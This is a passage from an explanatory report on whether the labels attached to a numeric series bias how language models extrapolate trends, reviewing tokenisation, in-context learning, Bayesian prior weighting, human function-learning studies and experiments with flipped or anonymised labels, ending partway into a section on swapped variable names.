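# Do cover stories bias language models when they extrapolate numeric trends?

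## Background: how a language model continues a series, and what a cover story adds

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text goes on, and it continues a list of numbers as readily as a sentence. Suppose a user types in six yearly values and asks for the seventh. The values might come with any of these labels:

- Series A: 41, 44, 46, 49, 52, 54
- Smartphones per 100 people: 41, 44, 46, 49, 52, 54
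- Households with a landline telephone, per 100: 41, 44, 46, 49, 52, 54

A straight line through the six points reaches about 57 next. The first label gives little other information to use. Under the second, anyone who knows about smartphones would expect the climb to continue. The third is odd because landlines have been disappearing for years, so a reader might suspect that the rise is about to stop. The model has picked up the same facts about telephones from its training text. If it answers 57 under the first label and 55 under the third, the difference could be a mistake or a sensible use of those facts.

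The label in this example is a cover story, meaning the words that describe what a set of numbers measures. "Series A" is a neutral story because it names no real subject. The smartphone label is an aligned story because the model would predict the trend shown from the label alone, and the landline label is an opposed story because the model would predict the reverse. The story effect is the forecast under a story minus the forecast for the same numbers under the neutral story. In the invented answers above, the landline story has an effect of −2.

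As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that presents the same numeric trend with each of a full set of matched cover stories. Researchers have done a good deal of work on how models continue numbers given without a story, and an older literature covers how labels affect people.

### Examples, priors and extrapolation

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its predictions. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model, but it can still pick up a new pattern from examples in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and continuing the six values with 57 is a small example of it.

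The model's forecast can also draw on its prior, which is what it would predict about a quantity without the data in the prompt. For example, it might predict that the number of landlines will fall. Bayes' rule gives the correct weights for the prior and the data when the prior and the amount of noise are specified.

Priors can influence predictions most in extrapolation, which means predicting beyond the range of the data. If the 46 were missing from the series, we could estimate it fairly well from its neighbours, 44 and 49. The data don't constrain the value after 54 in the same way. Many rules fit the six points but give different values for the seventh, so the prediction has to depend on something besides the data, possibly a cover story.

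### From digits to a forecast

A language model receives a number as a sequence of tokens, not as a quantity. A tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model predicts one token at a time. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building the vocabulary, gives common strings their own tokens, which suits words better than numbers. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 42235630, which the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-3 cut into 422, 35 and 630. Changing a single digit can move the cuts, so two nearly equal quantities can reach the model as quite different sequences of tokens.

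Newer tokenisers split numbers more regularly, but not all in the same way. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer versions of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes grouping digits in threes from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1|234|567 and each group keeps a fixed place value.

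These choices change the task. When a series rises from 99 to 100, the number goes from two tokens to three in Qwen but stays at one in Llama-3, according to the counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). A model that writes the whole answer as a single token must compute it in one pass through the network, while a model that writes digit by digit only has to compute the next digit in each pass. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) treats these as two separate tasks for the model to learn. The cover story should not affect any of this as long as the digits, spaces and separators stay exactly the same, but a dollar sign that appears in one story and not another could break that condition.

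Gruver and colleagues built a forecasting method, LLMTime, on this mechanism. They put spaces between digits so that GPT-3's tokeniser would make each digit a separate token, put commas between time steps, and dropped the decimal point, which is redundant once the number of decimals is fixed. In this format, the telephone series would end "4 9 , 5 2 , 5 4 ,". The extra spaces hurt performance for LLaMA models, whose tokeniser already separated digits.

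From there the forecast grows one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next: say 0.9 to "5" and 0.08 to "6". The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, gets a 5, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If "7" now has probability 0.4, the chance of the digits 57 is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and a comma then closes the number. In general, for digits d₁ to dₙ,

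p(d₁, …, dₙ) = p(d₁) × p(d₂ | d₁) × … × p(dₙ | d₁, …, dₙ₋₁).

The first digit limits the value to a broad interval, and each later digit limits it to a tenth of the previous interval. With n decimal places, each string of digits represents an interval of width 10⁻ⁿ, so dividing the string's probability by that width gives a density over continuous values. To forecast further ahead, the program adds each sampled value to the series and repeats the loop to sample the next one.

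One run gives one possible future, so Gruver and colleagues drew about 20, took the median at each time step as the point forecast, and used the quantiles to express uncertainty. The spread matters as much as the median here, because a landline story could leave the median at 57 and still split the samples into two groups, one where the rise continues and one where it collapses. LLMTime can represent a forecast with two peaks, whereas many standard statistical methods assume only one. Someone who asks a chatbot for the next value usually sees a single draw, which doesn't show the spread.

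### What models do with bare numbers

LLMTime did well for its time, coming first or second in average error on each of three benchmark collections (29 datasets in all) against methods made for time series. It had no training on the series in question. Gruver and colleagues attributed this performance to a preference for simple rules. They generated noisy values of x + cos(x), fitted formulas of varying length to them, and found that GPT-3 gave the highest likelihood to formulas that balanced fit against brevity. Language models' tendency to repeat themselves is a nuisance in prose but helps with seasonal series, and continuing 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4 only requires adding 1.4 each time.

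GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3, partly because its tokeniser made it hard to split numbers into single digits and probably also because of its training on human feedback. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 also tended to do worse than the base versions. These models are several generations old, so their ranking is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would perform.

One comparison in that work bears indirectly on the effect of labels. LLMTime clearly beat PromptCast, an earlier method that phrased the forecast as an English question that included the dataset's name. But PromptCast also lacked LLMTime's digit spacing and rescaling, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

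A year later, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, tested 12 language models on regression (predicting an output from one or more inputs). The prompt listed 50 examples under the names "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and "Output", then a new set of inputs with the output left blank. In this report's terms, every prompt had a neutral story. On a linear problem in which one input of three mattered, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14 over 100 runs, compared with 0.12 for ordinary linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4 and 5.32 for random forests, a standard machine-learning method. The models' explanations sometimes did not match the numbers they predicted, which is a reason to measure a story effect from the forecasts rather than from the explanations.

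Much of this early success came on clean data. In *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) took mathematical curves that GPT-4 had continued perfectly and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1. The noise was hardly visible on a plot, but the error rose sharply. On real series from the Monash archive, a public collection of forecasting data, similar noise raised the error of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.70 to 0.89. GPT-4's error rose only from 0.70 to 0.73, and the small Llama 2 did not get worse by that measure. A simple linear model, fitted only to the input series, stayed at 0.71. Longer inputs and smoothing helped the language models only a little. Park and colleagues suspect the token encoding, since a tiny change in value can change several digits, but they do not establish the mechanism.

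Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, then reported an apparently opposite result. Adding noise improved forecasts across nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. But Park and colleagues disturbed a series once and forecast from the result, while Yin and colleagues made several copies of the series, added fresh noise to each at a level they had tuned on separate data, and took the median of the forecasts, which tends to cancel errors caused by particular digits. Both results are consistent with models relying too heavily on the exact digits. A two-point shift in the forecast between labels therefore means little until one knows how far the forecast moves when the label stays the same and only the last decimal changes.

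How good could a forecast from bare numbers be? Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, had an answer, because they generated their data from a known prior. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. Its kernel, k(x, x′), says how strongly the values at two inputs tend to go together, and so whether typical functions are smooth or jagged. Given observed values y with noise variance σ², the best prediction at a new point is

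k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

where K holds the kernel values among the observed points, k* holds those between the observed points and the new one, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the values already seen.

Akata and colleagues drew 200 functions from each of four kernels and gave Qwen-3 models between 0 and 49 examples from each function. They compared the models' errors with those of the Gaussian process and of a simple rule that copies the value at the nearest known input. The models did far better than the simple rule and came close to the Gaussian process as the number of examples grew. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did better than the 8-billion-parameter model and hardly differed from each other. This task was easier than continuing a series, because the inputs were drawn at random from a fixed range and most test points had neighbours on both sides.

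In the same experiment, the most jagged kernel best explained the models' answers on functions of one input. This is partly an artefact, since jagged kernels allow a wider spread and so make almost any answer look likelier. The most jagged kernel even best explained the answers of a Gaussian process built on the smooth kernel. After a correction, the smooth kernels sometimes explained the models' answers better, but the answers still fitted functions that vary over short distances better than ones that change slowly. Further training on smooth functions moved the models towards smoothness, so this tendency is not permanent.

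A forecast made under a neutral story therefore still reflects the model's priors. Akata and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Julian Coda-Forno and others that GPT-3 favours rising functions, though examples in the prompt can shift this preference. A model with that preference might continue the smartphone series upwards even if it ignored the word "smartphones". That is why the forecast under "Series A" is subtracted before any effect is attributed to the label.

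### Cover stories in experiments on people

The term "cover story" comes from psychology. *Deception in Social Psychology Experiments* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) describes it as a false account of what a study is about. For example, students in an experiment on violent video games and aggression were told that it concerned motor skills. According to a glossary from Oxford University Press, the story is meant to win people's cooperation while disguising the hypothesis.

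In research on function learning, "cover story" has a milder meaning. Participants see one quantity, guess a second, and then see the right answer, over many trials. The cover story tells them what the quantities are. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues reviewed these experiments in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*. Under what they call a "neutral" cover story, people start out expecting a rising straight line, and they learn rising relations faster than falling ones. Labels help learning when they fit the relation and hurt it when they clash. Their example of a clash is labeling the quantities "price" and "quality" when the training data show quality falling as price rises. Even then, people gradually adjust to the data.

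Byun, in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people tended to fall back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the training function very well. If language models behave similarly, prior knowledge could bias a model's forecast of the seventh landline value even if the model described the first six perfectly. That is a guess from human data, but it is a good reason to test forecasts as well as fit.

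Letting prior knowledge influence a forecast can also be sensible. People who extend a trend usually flatten it, placing their forecasts below a rising line and above a falling one. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, asked volunteers to extend graphs of sales figures and found the usual flattening for steep trends, but the opposite for shallow ones and for curves already levelling off. They concluded that people adjust their forecasts towards the growth they consider typical. Real growth does tend not to last, and forecasters who built damping into statistical methods got better results on large collections of real series.

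The human experiment most like the telephone example had mixed results. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024), in *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, showed each of 640 people two growth curves and asked, in effect, which would get further. Some read that the curves showed views of music videos, others that they showed vaccinations in two countries. Overall accuracy was almost the same, 61.8% for videos and 62.9% for vaccinations. But people did better with the video story when an accelerating curve was paired with one that was levelling off, and better with the vaccination story when the levelling curve was paired with a straight line. The vertical scale and the wording of the question also changed with the story, so these differences may not be due to the story alone. A test on language models can easily make a cleaner comparison.

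### The header on the column

When someone pastes a table into a chatbot and asks for the next few rows, the column header serves as a cover story. This often helps. The model can infer from "percent of households" that 104 is impossible, and from "ice cream sales" that the values probably rise in summer.

A cover story becomes a problem when the user is looking for a departure from what most people believe. Suppose a health official asks a model to extend a series of reported vaccine side effects, to find out where these particular reports are heading. If the model has learned that such reports usually tail off, it may lower the forecast for that reason alone. The official sees one plausible number and has no forecast for the same data labeled "Series A" to compare it with.

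## Deciding when a shift in the forecast is a bias

Suppose the health official relabels the same figures "Series A" and pastes them in again, and the new forecast is eight points higher. Whether the original forecast was biased depends on what the official wanted from it. There are three reasonable standards, and the same forecast can count as biased under one but not another.

Under the instruction standard, the model should do what the user asked. If the user asked it only to continue the numbers, any effect of the story beyond sampling noise is an error, even if it brings the forecast closer to the truth. In formal logic, likewise, an argument's validity never depends on its subject. People are nonetheless more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and language models have the same tendency, according to the review *Levels of Analysis for Large Language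 Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025).

Under the coherence standard, the label may shift the forecast, but only as far as the model's own prior justifies. If that prior is that side-effect reports tail off, the forecast can reflect it. Giving the prior more or less weight than the model's own uncertainty justifies is an error.

The accuracy standard compares forecasts with later outcomes across many real series of the kind the label names. It needs many series because even a good method will sometimes miss by chance. If the label makes the forecasts less accurate on average, it does harm, even if each shift looked sensible at the time. None of the standards depends on why the forecast moved, so they apply both to simple framing effects and to motivated reasoning, in which a preferred conclusion shapes the analysis.

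Psychologists who study judgment have a similar scheme. Kenneth Hammond separated coherence from accuracy, which he called "correspondence", and argued that people often look irrational when judged on coherence but competent when judged on accuracy. In *Introduction to the special issue*, written for a journal issue on the subject, Dunwoody (2009) argued that the scheme also needs a criterion based on goals. The instruction standard is close to that, except that the goal is the user's, not the forecaster's. In *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, Polonioli (2015) complains that both terms have changed meaning since Hammond introduced them. A tester should therefore write down which definition they are using before collecting any forecasts.

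If a user asks for a straight line and the model flattens it, the model has not followed the instruction, but its forecast can still be more accurate. This flattening, called trend damping, improved accuracy on the real series that Harvey and Reimers cite.

A forecast can also be coherent but inaccurate, because the forecaster reasons correctly from a false belief. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked students to guess the total length of a pharaoh's reign from the number of years he had ruled so far. The guesses were somewhat too high. The researchers also asked 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, far above the historical figure. When they put that belief into Bayes' rule, the results closely matched the original guesses. For a pharaoh 11 years into his reign, the researchers' formula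 gives a total of about 23 years with the students' prior and about 17 with the historical one.

### How large a shift the prior justifies

To apply the coherence standard, we need a number to compare the story effect with. For a straight-line trend, a short calculation gives that number. Our example uses eight monthly counts of reported side effects, at times 1 to 8, with a mean of 113.5. The best-fitting line rises by 3 a month, and the counts scatter around it with a standard deviation (SD) of 4, which we treat as known. We assume that the label leads the model to expect a slope of −1, with an SD of 1.

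Bayes' rule combines the two slopes in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The precision of a fitted slope depends on the noise and on how widely the time points spread around their own mean, here 4.5:

- Sum of squared distances from the mean time: 2 × (3.5² + 2.5² + 1.5² + 0.5²) = 42
- Precision of the data: 42 / 4² = 2.625
- Precision of the prior: 1 / 1² = 1
- Justified prior weight: 1 / (1 + 2.625) = 0.276
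- Posterior slope: 0.276 × (−1) + 0.724 × 3 ≈ 1.90

The justified prior weight is the share of the answer that should come from the label. To turn the slope into a forecast, we assume a flat prior on the level of the series, meaning that the label gives no information about how high the counts should be. The line then passes through the centre of the data, 113.5 at time 4.5, which is 7.5 months before time 12. The forecast is 113.5 + 7.5 × 3 = 136.0 with the fitted slope and 113.5 + 7.5 × 1.90, or about 127.7, with the posterior slope.

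The justified story effect is therefore about −8.3, so the official's gap of eight points meets the coherence standard. If the model had forecast 120, the gap would have been 16. The prior alone would have produced a gap of 4 × 7.5 = 30, so the model's prior weight would have been 16/30 = 0.53, nearly twice what its beliefs justified.

That verdict depends on how confident the model is. The justified effect would be −2.6 if the prior had an SD of 2 instead of 1, and −18.1 if it had an SD of 0.5. A tester who misjudges the prior's SD by a factor of two can easily call a coherent forecast biased, or miss a real bias. The prior may also be unstable, because language models' probability judgments are not always consistent with one another. Ku and colleagues describe GPT-4 giving probabilities to related events that systematically broke the rules of probability.

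A pull towards the prior is also only weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) fits models' estimates with the same kind of weighted average, but cautions that a pull towards any fixed anchor looks much the same. Bayesian averaging differs in that the weight changes when the evidence does. The table uses the slope, noise and prior from the example but adds more months of data. Each forecast is for four months past the last point.

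| Data points | Justified prior weight | Posterior slope | Justified story effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.276 | 1.90 | −8.3 |
| 12 | 0.101 | 2.60 | −3.8 |
| 16 | 0.045 | 2.82 | −2.1 |
| 24 | 0.014 | 2.95 | −0.9 |

The weight falls quickly because the precision of an estimated slope grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, so tripling the series from 8 to 24 points makes the slope about 27 times as precise. At 24 points, the width of the prior matters much less, and even the very confident prior with an SD of 0.5 justifies a weight of only 0.05. A story effect that does not shrink as data accumulate is therefore the clearest sign of bias, and a tester can look for it without knowing the model's prior exactly.

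There are exceptions. A forecaster who gives a rising slope zero probability can follow Bayes' rule and still never come to expect one. Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that the beliefs of two ideally rational agents can move further apart even with unlimited shared evidence. Neither case can arise in the example, because both forecasters use the same straight-line model and neither rules out any slope.

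The exception most likely to matter in practice is a label that gives information about the future that past data can't supply. Harvey and Reimers point out that growth which will eventually level off can look exactly like exponential growth at first. If the label is "percent of households", the forecast can't go above 100, however many rising points come before it. We should expect a label's effect to shrink as data points are added when the label suggests a slope that the data can also estimate, but not when it implies a ceiling or a coming change of direction.

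### Whether models update like this

A Bayesian benchmark can be useful even if models only roughly follow Bayes' rule, because departures from it show which behaviour needs explaining. It would still help to know how large those departures usually are. Most of the evidence on this comes from coin flips, which have an exact Bayesian answer but no trend.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models on 50 differently worded sentences about a coin flip, recording the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. The researchers then added a sentence stating how often the coin landed heads. This had little effect on models without instruction tuning (extra training in following requests), which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated rate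 slightly better, mainly when it was 0% or 100%.

Actual flips influenced the predictions much more than the description did. Three flips in the prompt brought them considerably closer to the coin's true bias, though even 100 did not make them match it fully. Larger models did no better, and in the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters) the largest model mostly did worse than the smaller ones.

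Gupta and colleagues also switched coins partway through, from one that landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips to one that landed heads 25% of the time for the next 50. An ordinary Bayesian count of heads and tails matched the general shape of the models' predictions. The match improved, in some cases to almost perfect, when the researchers multiplied the old counts by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip. A γ of 1 leaves the old counts unchanged. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. It was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version.

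These values of γ limit how much evidence can build up. Because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), a sequence of any length counts for at most about eight flips in Llama-3.1-8B, or about two in the instruction-tuned version. Some forgetting was appropriate here because the coin did change, and the same models might forget less if it stayed the same.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models' errors came mostly from poor priors and not from poor updating. This is only partly reassuring about cover stories, because the prior in their formula fades along with the old flips, whereas a label stays in the prompt and the model can use it again at every forecast. If a label kept an influence worth four flips while the data never counted for more than eight, the prior would keep at least a third of the weight however long the series became. This is a conjecture about one way a story's effect could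 fail to shrink.

Later work found more trouble with the size of the updates. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters by showing each one 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%.

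Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much weight a model gives its existing belief when it sees new evidence. They gave the model a set of flips, added 16 new ones, and used how much of the old prediction remained to measure the belief's weight in flips. A belief based on 64 flips should have a weight of 64. Across nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the flips, and from 9 to 151 when the prompt gave only the totals. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest.

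Misjudging how much evidence the data provide would change a story's effect on the forecast even if the model's prior were reasonable. Suppose a label is worth ten observations. Against 64 data points, it should get a weight of 10/74, or 0.14. If the model treats those 64 points as if they were only 20, the label gets a weight of 10/30, or 0.33.

Reasoning before answering largely fixed the problem. Three of the open models wrote down the old totals, added the new flips and answered from the sum. They then gave the 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 flips in either format. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave them the weight of about 64 in both formats, while GPT-6 Sol gave flips reported as totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of listed flips. So a bias found in a small model that answers immediately may not exist in a current model that works through the numbers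 first.

Li and colleagues' experiment also helps explain why the models in Gupta and colleagues' earlier study, which looked only at next-word predictions, ignored the stated bias. In the smaller models, listed flips mainly changed the prediction of the next outcome, while verbal statements mainly changed the answer to a direct question about the coin. When the share of heads in a list of 64 flips rose by 10 percentage points, Llama-3.1-8B's predicted probability of heads on the next flip rose by about 7 points. When a stated rate rose by the same amount, the prediction hardly changed. A cover story is also a verbal statement, so it might have little effect when a model continues a list and a large effect when a user asks for a forecast in a sentence, which is a reason to test both.

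Models can also rely on their priors too little. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that background information helped models choose experiments on average, but not reliably. The models seem to have discarded most of their prior beliefs after the first batch of results, rather than sticking to those beliefs and ignoring the results.

The method behind that finding would also suit trend forecasts, because it doesn't require knowing the prior. A coherent forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable from its current belief. If forecasts under the side-effects label start low and reliably climb as each month's data is added, the early forecasts were too low. Any forecaster can be surprised once, so a climb in one series is weak evidence, but the same climb across many series would be hard to explain without bias.

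### Whether the model should use the story at all

There is a good argument for reversing the approach taken so far, which treats the neutral forecast as the starting point and the label as something that pulls the model away from it. The right forecast from the same number can depend on what the number measures. Suppose someone gives you the number 6 and asks what the final total will be. If a film has taken $6 million so far, Griffiths and Tenenbaum's analysis gives a best guess of about $9 million. If a child is 6 years old and the total is the child's lifespan, the best guess is about 75 years.

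Without a label, a standard all-purpose prior predicts double the number given. The prediction here would be 12, which is too high for the film and absurd for the child. "Series A" is useful for measuring the effect of a label, but there is no particular reason to treat the forecast it produces as the correct one.

People use labels well in this way. Griffiths and Tenenbaum gave 350 students questions of this kind and compared their median guesses with the best possible predictions from real data. The two were indistinguishable for film takings, film lengths, poem lengths, life spans and terms in the US House of Representatives. Labels can help language models too. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Variable names provide priors* that naming the variables made models' predictions on real datasets more accurate, mostly when examples were scarce. A model that ignored labels would often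 forecast less accurately.

However, the user may not know or share the model's prior. Bayesian philosophers have long disagreed about whether a correct prior exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a subjective school that permits any prior whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and an objective school that also requires the prior to be free of bias but has trouble stating exactly what that means. On the subjective view, the official and the model can have different priors without either being wrong. Under certain conditions, the official can expect the two sets of probabilities to converge as both are updated on more of the same data, but that may take longer than the official can wait.

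The official also can't easily work out how much of the forecast came from the prior. Ma and colleagues, who also fitted a Bayesian observer to five models, measured prior weights from 0.04 to 0.81 depending on the model. A steep trend combined with a strong prior belief can produce the same forecast of 127.7 as a gentle trend with no prior belief.

Sharing the model's prior doesn't solve the problem either if the official doesn't realise that the model has already used it. Suppose the official also expects a slope of −1 with an SD of 1, and mistakes the model's slope of 1.90 for a plain summary of the eight counts. Combining the two slopes gives 0.276 × (−1) + 0.724 × 1.90, or about 1.10, which lowers the forecast for time 12 again, from 127.7 to 121.7. This counts the same prior twice, so a series that was rising by 3 a month appears to be rising by only about 1.1.

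## What happens when names and examples disagree

The side-effects calculation showed how far an assumed prior should move the forecast. Experimenters can also give a model examples that contradict what the words suggest, and see whether it follows the examples or the words. Some of the clearest early tests had models predict labels such as "positive" and "negative" rather than numbers.

### Flipped labels

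Suppose a prompt lists film reviews with their sentiment labels swapped, so favorable reviews are marked "negative" and unfavorable ones "positive". The model then has to label a final, favorable review. If it answers "positive", it is relying on what the word means, and if it answers "negative", it has picked up the reversed rule from the examples.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran this test on five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. Each prompt had 16 examples per class. The researchers flipped a growing share of the example labels but always scored answers against the true ones, so a model that followed the flipped labels scored low. When they flipped every label, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT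 model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% across the tasks. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%. The small models hardly changed their answers.

Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override a word's meaning as they get larger. The evidence is strongest within the PaLM family, whose models differ only in size. It's weaker across families, because the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. The researchers counted all the GPT-3 models as "small" because they behaved alike, which makes the claim about size partly circular.

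They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". These labels work like a neutral story because they reveal nothing about the reviews, so the model has to learn the rule from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were no better than chance, and only the 540-billion-parameter model did well.

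Instruction tuning made models better at learning from examples labeled "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 percentage points for the smallest PaLM, but worse at reversing a familiar label. With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels went as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the models they use may be more likely to follow a label's usual meaning when the examples contradict it.

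### Can small models flip their labels?

A later study, Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), appeared to settle the question for models of up to 12 billion parameters. Krishna Kumar gave eight open models up to eight examples from eight classification tasks, with either correct or flipped labels. The main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero in every condition. Krishna Kumar concluded that a few examples can't override what a label means in models of this size, and that users who need to override it should use methods such as symbol tuning, which trains the model further on arbitrary labels.

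The override rate had to be zero because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which are never the same. For a good review, the true label is POS and the flipped one is NEG. In the tasks with three or four classes, the flip moved every label to the next class. A model that had learned the reversed rule perfectly would also have scored zero.

The accuracy figures are more useful, and they show partial flipping. In a two-class task, every wrong answer is the flipped label. On IMDB film reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label 48.4% of the time and the flipped label 51.6% of the time. The base version flipped more often on another sentiment task, where its accuracy was 91.9% with eight correct examples and 37.4% with eight flipped ones. That is well below chance but well short of a full reversal. Gemma-3-4B still scored 81.6% with flipped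 examples.

With more examples, some of these models might have followed the flipped labels more often. The base Llama's accuracy on that sentiment task was 83.4% with two flipped examples, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, and was still dropping quickly when the experiment stopped. Wei and colleagues had used 32 examples for a two-class task.

Krishna Kumar's prompts also opened with an instruction to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG. A model that kept giving the true label may have been relying on its prior or following that instruction, and the result can't distinguish the two. Cover stories have the same ambiguity. If a user writes that a column shows landlines per 100 households, there is some reason for the model to use that information even when the numbers look odd.

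### Named and anonymised numbers

A numeric prediction can fall anywhere between the value the words suggest and the value the examples suggest, whereas a classifier has to choose one label or the other. This makes it possible to measure how much weight the model gives the words.

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict insurance costs, used-car prices and students' chances of admission to graduate programmes. One prompt gave the variables' real names, another called them "Feature 1" and "Output", and a third kept the real names but replaced the outputs in the examples with random numbers.

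Predictions were worst when the example outputs were random, and they got worse as the number of random examples rose. A model that relied only on the names would have done no worse with 100 random examples than with 10. These models were evidently learning from the outputs, even when the names would have been a better guide.

With genuine outputs, the names helped most when there were 10 examples, and by 100 the named and anonymised prompts did about equally well. Names made almost no difference to the admissions predictions, which Nafar and colleagues attribute to the models having seen little data of that kind. When they used a real but irrelevant name, such as "married" for a column that recorded smoking, the results matched those of the anonymised prompt.

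Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating LLMs’ Capabilities as Functional Approximators*, found a larger gap. They gave GPT-4 100 examples and asked whether other people had a high or low income. It was right 62.6% of the time from the raw numbers and 79.4% with the descriptions. A small neural network trained on the same 100 examples scored 73.9%. GPT-4 also had trouble with most of ten simple mathematical functions and did well only on the easiest, such as straight lines and parabolas. The researchers concluded that the model was weak at finding patterns in raw data but strong at using what it already knew.

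However, the gap of nearly 17 points in the income comparison can't be attributed to the names alone. The raw version also converted categories such as "PhD" into numbers between 0 and 1, while the described version kept the words and included an instruction for GPT-4 to actively use its knowledge. The general pattern is still relevant to cover stories, because the wording can influence a model's answer more when the model interprets the numbers poorly.

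### Names across 20 datasets

In the most thorough work on this question, from November 2026, Ma and colleagues tested five models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 20 datasets, on subjects including the strength of concrete, bus ridership and the size of children's teeth. The models saw up to 100 examples and had to reply with a single number, with reasoning switched off. Six of the datasets came out after all five models' training data ended, so the models were less likely to be recalling those answers.

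The table shows accuracy as the median R² across models and datasets. R² is one minus the ratio of the predictions' squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

| Examples in the prompt | Anonymised | Real names | Gain from names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.4 | −0.335 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.343 |
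| 10 | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.236 |
| 25 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.040 |

The names alone were not enough for a good prediction, but adding them to five examples helped a great deal, raising R² in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. With 100 examples, most of this advantage had disappeared, as expected if the names act as a prior.

Ma and colleagues then mismatched the names and values in several ways, always with five examples. When they multiplied each column by a hidden factor, so that the magnitudes no longer made sense, the gain from names fell from 0.343 to 0.234. When they attached the right set of names to the wrong columns, the gain fell to 0.046. With names from an unrelated field, the change was −0.063, and a paired comparison detected no difference from having no names.

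That last result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the models largely ignore a description that makes no sense for the data. But an opposed cover story can still make sense. A rise in landlines, for example, would be surprising but not absurd, so there is no obvious reason to expect a model to ignore the label.

Naming the inputs raised R² by 0.334 on its own, while naming the quantity to be predicted raised it by only 0.063. In a simple time series the only input is time, so the cover story is the name of the quantity to be predicted. The smaller gain doesn't show that cover stories have little effect, because these datasets had between 4 and 30 input columns, and knowing that the output is "shear force" doesn't reveal which column is which. A series of yearly values has no input columns to tell apart, so the output's name carries nearly all the information that words can add.

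Telling the models to treat the names as meaningful made almost no difference, so they were already doing this without being told. Reasoning did not help much either. With five named examples, turning reasoning on raised R² in 49 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset, and the median change was close to zero, although the reasoning budget was modest.

### Swapping the names while keeping the numbers

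In real datasets the names and the examples usually point the same way, so better accuracy doesn't reveal which of them the model would follow in a conflict. Ma and colleagues therefore built 25 tasks from textbook formulas with two inputs. One formula gives the deflection of a loaded beam, meaning how far it bends:

deflection = C / (width × depth³).

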